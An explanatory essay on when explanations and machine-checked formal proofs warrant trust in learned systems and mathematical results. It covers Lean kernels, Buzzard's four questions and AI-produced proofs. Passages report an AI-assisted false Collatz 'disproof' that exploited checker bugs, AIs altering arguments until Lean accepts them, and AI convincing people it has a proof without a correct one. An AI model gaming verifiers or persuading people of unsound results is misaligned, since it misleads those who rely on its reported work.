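# When an explanation of a learned system warrants trust, compared with formal proof

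## What do proof, explanation and warranted trust mean here?

A learned system, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, is a computer program that gets its behaviour from numbers set in training, not from rules that a person wrote. People who depend on one usually want a reason to think it will do its job, which a formal proof or an explanation can provide. A formal proof shows that a precisely stated claim follows from stated assumptions, and a machine can check it even if no one understands it. An explanation is an account, meant for people, of why the system behaves as it does. It is simpler than the system, and usually approximate and open to revision.

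### Training, weights and tests

Most learned systems today are neural networks, which turn input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into output numbers that stand for an answer. The program multiplies the inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. It repeats these steps through many layers to produce the output. Programmers choose the layout of this calculation, and training sets the weights.

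A toy network that multiplies its input by a single weight, w, shows how training sets weights. Its one training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the network outputs 2. The training program measures the error as the square of the gap, (2w − 6)², which is 16. The slope of that error is 4(2w − 6), or −16, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises w by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. The next step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and after enough steps w settles near 3. This procedure is called gradient descent. Real training adjusts millions or billions of weights at once in the same way, using many examples.

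Anyone can read the toy network, because a weight of 3 means "triple the input". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically do not know how a large network performs its task, even though they know every weight exactly, can rerun any computation and can intervene at any point in it. The quantities that matter in the computation generally do not correspond to single weights or units, so researchers have to guess at them and then look for them, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

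Developers mostly judge a learned system by its results. They set aside part of their labelled data before training, then count how often the trained system is right on that part. This held-out test measures accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data, which may not be the cases that matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94.0% of the held-out messages correctly, but only 57.3% of a set of web pages on the same subjects, 819 on each, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier had been using words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class. The held-out messages had the same quirks, so testing on them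 could not reveal the problem.

### Formal proofs and what checks them

A formal proof is a derivation in which every step follows an explicit rule. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) puts the standard strictly: the checking has to go all the way back to the axioms. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, gives a small case that shows how fine the steps are. Two rules define addition on the natural numbers:

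- n + 0 = n
- n + next(m) = next(n + m), where next(m) is the number after m

The first rule is that n + 0 = n. The similar claim that 0 + n = n is not one of the rules, so it needs a proof, which uses induction. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now suppose that 0 + m = m for some number m. By the second rule, 0 + next(m) = next(0 + m), which equals next(m) by the supposition. So the claim holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, which means it holds for all of them. A computer can check this proof because checking it requires no intuition about numbers.

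A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean is the main example here. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* includes a complete one-line proof, `example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl`. The part before `:=` is the statement, and `rfl` is a command that proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same thing.

Proof assistants are large programs, so they have bugs. Their designers therefore have a small part of the program, called the kernel, check each proof step. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is 430 lines of code. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users need not trust the surrounding automation, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. Lean's kernel, for example, accepts "true by definition" as a proof of n + 0 = n but rejects it for 0 + n = n.

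Avigad (2020), in *Foundations*, describes formal verification of a program or machine as writing a mathematical description of the system, writing a specification of the properties it should have, and proving that the system meets the specification. The specification is easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof assistant's kernel would accept a correct proof that the empty-list program meets the incomplete specification, because it checks the proof only against the stated specification, not against what the customer wanted.

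### Explanations

In science, an explanation answers a "why" question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation compresses: it lets a person recover or predict a long series of observations from a short account. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. One short rule predicts its answers on 60 further photographs, which is that it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

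"It detects snow" is a short explanation of that classifier. A person can use it to predict that a husky photographed in snow will probably be classified as a wolf. It leaves out details such as how much snow is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that explanations are normally incomplete, since often only a complete description of a model could match it completely. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the network does or computes. Researchers have to test faithfulness because a neat explanation can be false.

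### Trust, and trust with good grounds

Trust is an attitude, and people can have it for bad reasons. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, written with Ana Marasović and Yoav Goldberg, separate the attitude from the property that ought to produce it. Their definitions always mention a "contract", meaning some stated thing that the system is supposed to do:

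- A system is *trustworthy* with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the system with respect to a contract if they believe it is trustworthy in that respect and accept the risk of its failing.
- The trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

The last definition comes with a test, which is to change how well the system can keep the contract and see whether the person's trust changes too. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look polished. If someone secretly made its predictions worse, the user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. It would be unwarranted even if the program were excellent, though the user would then avoid harm by luck.

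The newsgroup classifier shows that a test score can create unwarranted trust as easily as a polished interface can. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words from the data. Accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, while the held-out score fell from 94.0% to 88.6%. Someone choosing by the held-out score would have put more trust in the first classifier, which did worse on the web pages. The same score could still warrant trust under a narrower contract, to sort more messages from those newsgroups. Jacovi and Miller say test data can support trust in a given contract only if the data represent the cases in question, those cases do not drift much over time, and the measure of success corresponds to the contract.

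Here, warranted trust means reliance on a system, backed by good grounds for thinking it will do what people rely on it to do. This is slightly broader than the causal definition, but the two usually coincide, because good grounds would normally have looked different if the system had been worse. The word "reliance" is deliberate, because this definition requires no intentions on the system's side. Jacovi and Miller prefer "trust" for AI because people tend to credit AI with intentions, and they keep "reliance" for things like a stool that has to bear someone's weight. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, regards an AI system as a tool and warns against treating it as a person.

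It does need an object. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Between the two lies trust in one particular property. A bank that scores loan applicants by computer can illustrate all three:

| What the trust is in | Example |
|---|---|
| A prediction | This applicant's score is right |
| A property | Changing the applicant's recorded sex, and nothing else, never changes the score |
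| Conduct in general | The system will score next year's applicants sensibly and fairly |

Grounds for one of these may not support another. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows which kinds of case it gets right, a user can reasonably trust its answers in those cases and ignore the rest. Conversely, a proof of the property in the middle row would not establish that any given score is accurate. General conduct is the hardest to define because it combines many contracts, some of them unwritten. Shen proposes writing them out, with each contract specifying the range of inputs, the tasks and what counts as success, so that trustworthiness becomes the probability of success given the evidence.

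### Believing that, and understanding why

A person can have excellent grounds for believing something and no idea why it is so. Mathematics has clean examples, and Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses one about sums of two squares. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is again a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². This always happens. The shortest proof is school algebra: if x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², then

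xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Multiplying out both sides confirms it. The proof is complete, and it leaves most readers wondering where that expression came from.

A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is a square root of −1. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², which is the product of a + bi and its mirror image a − bi. The mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are exactly the norms of these numbers, so their products are also sums of two squares. The theorem is no truer than before, but the reader now sees it as one instance of something general and could probably rebuild the proof from memory.

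Avigad proposes to think of understanding as a set of abilities to think and reason, which other people can look for. Checking a proof is not enough to produce understanding, since mathematicians quite often verify one line by line and feel that they have not understood it. They normally hope for both certainty and understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, lists both among the values of the field, saying that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also convey why their conclusions are true. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) retells a thought experiment in which the philosopher Yehuda Rav separated certainty from understanding. He imagined an oracle that rules on the truth of any mathematical statement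 without giving reasons. Rav thought that the oracle would end mathematics, because new concepts and methods come from the search for proofs.

### Correct or not, understood or not

A justification may be correct or incorrect, and the person relying on it may or may not be able to follow it. All four combinations are common in daily life.

| | The person can follow it | The person cannot follow it |
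|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Four friends split a bill of 120 and see that each owes 30, because four thirties make 120 | A pupil divides by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, with no idea why the rule works |
| **Incorrect** | Someone in Europe says that summer is warm because the Earth is then closer to the Sun | An office relies on an inherited spreadsheet whose tangled formula skips the last row |

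The claim that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun is simple, and anyone can repeat it and reason from it. It is also wrong, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. Someone who can follow a justification therefore understands why something is so only if the justification is correct. A clear but false account can feel just like a clear and true one to the person following it, and this is a constant danger with explanations of learned systems. Clear mistakes can still be useful, and Weatherall and Wolfson argue that some incorrect proofs have been exceptionally valuable to mathematicians.

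The pupil and the office have a different difficulty, since neither can tell from the justification itself whether it is sound. Any good grounds they have for relying on it must come from elsewhere, such as a teacher, a long record of right answers, or an independent check. This situation is common. Doctors, Shen notes, trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand for a while and then gradually stop.

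Some mathematical proofs are now very large. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of machine-checked Lean without a conventional paper. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) asks how anyone can trust a proof that no human could trace in a lifetime, and what happens if the programs that check such proofs also become too large for people to audit. Users of a network that passes every test, or for which someone has proved a property, may likewise have a correct justification that nobody can follow. What that entitles them to believe is an open question, as is whether the missing understanding weakens their grounds or is a separate loss.

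## What does a machine check of a proof establish, and what is left to people?

If Lean accepts a proof and the checking software works, the formal statement follows from a short list of axioms. Someone still has to read that statement to check that it is the theorem people had in mind, even if nobody reads the proof.

### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a piece of code whose meaning depends on definitions stored elsewhere, such as the two rules for addition. For statements in research mathematics, most definitions come from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that human experts review.

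The author then supplies a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Lean runs the tactics and builds a proof term, a single formal expression that records the whole derivation. The tactic `decide` handles claims that a computation can settle. Its term for 2 + 2 = 4 is only `of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))`, according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean*. The term is short because the kernel does the computation later, while checking. Other tactics produce very long terms that take little effort to check.

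The kernel works out what the term proves and compares that with the statement. After that, a user can print the list of axioms on which the theorem depends. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups related objects into classes, related objects belong to equal classes.
- `Classical.choice`: there is a way to pick an element from anything non-empty.

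The list also shows gaps in a proof. An author can write `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean fills the gap with an extra axiom that appears in the list.

But an unproved assumption can also be a hypothesis in the theorem's statement, and then the axiom list does not show it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) gives an example. Fukui had written a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different perfect squares. The argument relied on certain polynomials not being squares of polynomials, but it needed their values never to be perfect squares. The first does not imply the second. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a perfect square. Lean accepted a proof, using only the three standard axioms, that the theorem holds *if* the missing claim does. Someone who checked the axioms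 but not the statement would think the problem was solved.

A last step is to recheck the proof outside the program that built it. Tactics are programs that can do anything to the computer that runs them. The Lean Language Reference therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For those it recommends Comparator. The user gives it a trusted "challenge" file, which contains the statement without a proof, and the untrusted "solution". According to the documentation that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a successful run guarantees that the solution proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel. Users can also export the proof term to an ordinary data file and check it with kernels written by other people, such as nanoda, which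 is written in Rust.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out what to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
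4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that claim is false. Lean still compiles the statement because it is properly formed.

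People would soon notice that slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, retell an example from work on the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The result bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended theorem needs one constant c that works for every packing. In the version that Thomas Hales established, c could depend on the packing. The two differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and a kernel would accept a correct proof of either.

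Reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

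Sometimes the Lean code published with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its AI-generated results, and the code for around 38 of them leaves out the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it was included. One of those papers proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

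Compiling is more mundane, but it can also be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The third and fourth questions concern code that changes what a name refers to or gets a bad proof past the kernel. Comparator and the independent kernels guard against these problems.

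A small audit suggests that asking whether the written claims match what was proved finds the most problems. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) applied this and the other questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

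### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files by Fukui's count, and came with only a four-page note. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and had held back a prose version of more than 250,000 pages.

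The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct, and gave reasons under each of Buzzard's questions.

| Question | Grounds |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's existing definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
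| Does it prove that statement? | Volunteers isolated the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two comparison tools matched it to the theorem Alpöge proved |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checkers worked on the exported file, so any malicious code in the original could not reach them.

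Much of this is public and repeatable. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the exported proof with logs of each check. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. The certificate also lists Lean's own kernel among the checkers of the exported file, which the public record did not yet support. According to Maier, that run had still not finished on the morning of 22 November, although the kernel had by then accepted all the files one at a time. Later that month, Fukui cited Sutherland's page for the proof's acceptance by six kernels.

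The statement is short enough to go through here. Mathlib's definition covers every complex number s that meets three conditions, and requires s to have real part 1/2:

- ζ(s) = 0
- s is not a negative even integer
- s ≠ 1

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the conditions by removing them. Without the second, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2. The third excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's construction happens to give it one there. An early version of the definition lacked the third condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the accidental value had been 0, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, who built the definition, showed that the value is about −0.977, so the condition makes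 no difference.

Fukui considers the people who did this work years earlier the real referees of Alpöge's theorem, although they could not have known it. They also had no stake in the result, which was a strength. The release includes three further statements, which extend the hypothesis to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. These were written for the release, so readers could not rely on years of earlier scrutiny. In two of them, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" would include actual zeros off the line and make the statement false.

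Volunteers then tried to shrink the proof. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that deleting unused code would remove about 8% at most, and that the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite. It has 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and is roughly 1/150 the length of the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, while the rewrite takes an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine that already has Mathlib.

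Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the compact edition with Comparator, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. Both releases use an identical file of statements but different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the two versions' definitions are equivalent. There was also still no readable proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide of 22 November depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

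### A false proof that passed the kernel

Four months earlier, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar had published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The "disproof" contained no `sorry`, and Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, notes that its axiom list was also clean. Brossard used the same bug to prove 0 = 1 from no axioms.

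The fault was in how the kernel handled nested definitions. Lean users define a new type by listing the ways to build its objects. For example, the natural numbers are built from 0 and a rule for the next number. A definition is nested when it uses the new type inside another type, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees. For these definitions, the kernel creates an auxiliary type. If the inner type had a parameter that played no part in building its objects, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. A malicious program could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The program had to pass its definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the nonsense.

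On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug could defeat Comparator too, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

Nanoda did not have this bug. Using several checkers helps because a false proof has to get past all of them, and programmers working separately in different languages do not usually make the same mistake. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the disproof, which exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in that version. Someone else had reported the nanoda bug, and the maintainer had fixed it a week before the kernel bug came to light. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

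Brossard took the episode to show that independent rechecking had not been enough. The developers replied, in effect, that rechecking still works, because the trick needed two separate faults, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Both points are fair. The value of rechecking depends on how different the checkers are, and adding more helps little if they share code. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

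More such bugs are likely. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported that nobody had ever found a soundness bug, meaning one that lets through a false proof, in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3. In Lean 4, there were two in July 2026 alone. Lean's notes (2026) for a release six days earlier describe the other, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of an OpenAI model. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

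Attacks can also target parts of Lean outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, nonsensical proof that gets Lean's check marks by exploiting a flaw in how Lean cuts up text. The flaw affected versions up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. So a successful compile would have been weak evidence by itself, and the checks on the exported file matter much more.

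### Can a derivation show what a statement means?

Better kernels would not help answer Buzzard's first question. Kallel and El Louadi trace the reason to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot guarantee what a physical computer will do. A derivation only connects formal statements with one another, so it cannot establish that a formal statement fits something outside the formal system.

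Kallel and El Louadi apply this to mathematics. Suppose someone wants a machine to prove that the formal statement S captures an informal question Q. The machine needs a formal version of Q to compare with S, so someone writes one, S′. Whether S′ captures Q is then open to the same doubt, as it would be for any further formal version. The process stops when someone judges that a formal statement captures Q.

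This is right about derivations, but it does not imply Kallel and El Louadi's further claim that the process always ends in an "unaided human judgement".

Deriving other results from a theorem can make this judgement much easier. Maier reports that the Riemann proof, combined with an older formal result, also yields Robin's inequality: for every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but does not involve the zeta function. Anyone who suspects a mistake in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this much simpler statement instead. They still have to judge whether it means what it should, but it contains less that they could misread.

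Buzzard makes a similar point about the finite simple groups, saying that by far the strongest evidence for the formal statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition left out one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that accidentally let in extra groups, since that would make it easier to prove that every simple group is on the list.

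An AI model can also compare a Lean statement with a paper. This is a judgement, not a derivation, so Fetzer's argument does not exclude it. How far to rely on that judgement depends on the model's record. There is reason for caution, since *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) collects cases in which AI systems changed the meaning of mathematics when translating it into Lean. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This result limits human readers as much as machines if the humans follow a fixed procedure. But it concerns all possible texts, so a particular twenty-line statement may still be easy to judge.

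Bastounis and colleagues also warn that even when the formal statement is right, Lean has checked only the Lean proof. An AI system that translates a paper can alter the argument until Lean accepts it, so the written proof may still be wrong. They argue that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The Lean check therefore gives less assurance to a reader who wants to learn the method from the paper than to one who only wants to know that the theorem is true.

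### How much is left to read

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much was left for people to check in ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs on 1 August 2026. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the files of statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the short files include 218 local definitions for 38 theorem statements, written for the release in place of Mathlib's or because Mathlib had none. One result, about the difficulty of a problem that matters in cryptography, has 40 of its own, including a new formal model of a computer. Other people had already checked the definition used for the Riemann hypothesis, but here a reader has to compare each new definition with the usual one. OpenAI's records list the review status as "agent-reviewed", so an AI system did the recorded review, though a person may have read the files as well.

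One of the ten results is a counterexample to a conjecture of the mathematician Alain Connes. The conjecture says that for certain infinite groups, an algebra built from the group is enough to recover the group. One of its conditions is that every conjugacy class (a set of elements related by the group's symmetries) must be infinite, except the one containing only the identity. Within a day, a critic objected that OpenAI's groups break this condition. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the objection, other commentators found an apparent error in the critic's group theory, and the critique looked machine-generated. The dispute was unresolved when Kallel and El Louadi wrote on 28 August. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), from the same month, gives two explicit groups that refute Connes' original conjecture. This is evidence that the conjecture is false, but it does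 not show whether OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the conjecture correctly.

Kallel and El Louadi's description of the file suggests that the objection can be settled without an expert, though they treat it as one that only an expert can settle. They say that OpenAI's formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a working kernel could not have accepted the theorem for groups that break the condition, and the critic must be wrong unless both kernels that OpenAI made provision for have a relevant bug. The kernels cannot check whether the other local definitions, such as the one for the algebra, are standard. A specialist in the field who also reads Lean would have to go through 223 lines to check that.

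## Can a correct proof that no one understands justify belief?

People can be justified in believing a theorem whose proof nobody understands, as long as they have good evidence that the proof is correct. Many of the best-known objections to such proofs don't contradict this, because they concern what mathematicians want from a proof besides the truth of its conclusion. A few do concern belief, and the debate over them began with a problem about colouring maps.

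### The four colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions never match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions, 1,936 of them by the count in *Truth Without Comprehension*, and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one. A computer then checked each arrangement, which nobody could have done by hand, and found that a map containing it could not be the smallest, because some smaller map would need five colours too. So no map needs five colours.

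The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this changed what mathematicians count as a proof:

1. Mathematicians can survey an ordinary proof, meaning that a person can go through all of it and check it.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four colour proof.
3. People therefore believe that part because a reliable machine ran a suitable program, which they know from experience.
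4. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical, like knowledge of the result of an experiment.

Tymoczko did not conclude that people should doubt the theorem. His conclusion is about what kind of grounds they have for it.

The idea of surveying a proof is older than the four colour debate. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, finds it in Ludwig Wittgenstein. He meant that people had to be able to reproduce a proof and recognise it as the same proof, not that it had to be short or easy. Machine proofs partly meet this standard. Everyone who compiled the Riemann proof got the same exported file, but their computers matched the files, and nobody recognised the argument.

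Tymoczko overrates ordinary proofs in his first premise. The original proof of the classification of the finite simple groups spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee read all of it. Mathematicians announced it as complete in 1983, but one case remained unproved until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Anyone who relied on the classification relied on other people's care and competence, which they also knew about from experience. Even someone who checks a long proof alone depends on their memory and concentration. Mathematics therefore had an empirical element well before 1976, though the computer made it harder to ignore.

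For the largest proofs, a person's reading of every step would be weaker evidence than a machine check. Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Someone who read 1,000 steps an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need a century to read 200 million. If they misjudged one step in a million, they would make about 200 mistakes.

The empirical premise has also become easier to test. To accept the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, people had to trust a program written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq checked. Readers now have to trust that kernel, a small general-purpose program that many other people use and try to break.

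### Taking a machine's word

The philosopher Tyler Burge's 1998 account conflicts with Tymoczko's third step. Burge held that people are entitled to accept what others tell them if they understand it and have no strong reason for doubt, without first establishing that the speaker is reliable. He thought someone can be entitled to accept a computer's result in much the same way. They need eyesight to read the claim on the screen, but seeing it there is not their evidence that it is true. If this is right, they need not infer the theorem from facts about the machine, and their knowledge of it need not be empirical.

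Mathematicians do give this kind of default trust to the axioms of set theory, for example, although Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms, if consistent, cannot prove their own consistency. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, compares this attitude to that of a shopper who glances at food labels and looks further only when something seems suspicious.

The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood warns, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. This is a ground for suspicion, so Burge's default entitlement does not cover an AI system's unsupported claim to have a proof. A proof that several independent kernels have accepted is much better supported, but the reader is then relying on the checks as evidence and does not need a default entitlement.

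Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, believes claims that Lean has verified but is still dissatisfied, calling this basically an appeal to authority (*Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). By the standard of René Descartes, who would accept nothing that he could doubt, Friedman does not *know* that OpenAI's results of October 2026 are true before studying them and being personally convinced. Descartes' standard is a good working habit for a mathematician but too strict as a definition of knowledge, because it implies that most mathematicians do not know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, and that perhaps nobody knows the classification of the finite simple groups.

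In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede come closer to an objection to belief. They hold that a proof has had to be intelligible and shareable to properly justify a mathematical belief. Mathematicians routinely trust one another, but a proof gives them a reason to believe that does not depend on testimony, since each of them can in principle check it alone.

Someone who checks a machine-checked proof on their own computer does not have to take another person's word for the result, but they lack a reason they can follow themselves. That is a loss, though the reason they still have is not always weaker. Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture had about 250 pages of argument for referees to read, besides its computations. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only "99% certain", and the later formal proof settled the matter.

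### Convincing a stranger

In 2009, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed a related condition, transferability, which Weatherall and Wolfson quote. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering each of its steps.

The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by doing a calculation with a second number, called the base, which the tester picks at random. A prime passes with every base, while a non-prime passes with at most a quarter of them. If a 300-digit number is not prime, the chance that it passes with 50 random bases is less than one in 10³⁰. Few published proofs are that secure, yet mathematicians do not count passing the test as a proof that the number is prime.

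A lack of transferability explains their reluctance. The tester can publish the 50 bases, but a reader cannot tell from the list whether the tester drew them at random or searched for 50 that happened to work. The reader has to trust the tester or run new tests.

A Lean proof does not have this weakness, because the file contains everything a checker needs and the author's honesty does not matter. It still fails Easwaran's condition as worded, since the expert is convinced by running a checker and never considers most of the steps. Machine-checked proofs are transferable if the purpose of transferability is to free readers from relying on the author, but large ones are not if the purpose is for experts to see for themselves why each step holds.

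### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known case against formal proofs in 1979, in a critique of attempts to prove computer programs correct. They argued that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem by reading its proof, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. Nobody does any of this with a long, unreadable formal proof, so they concluded that such a proof cannot give the confidence that an ordinary proof gives.

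On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument against this release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while reading one takes as much as ever.

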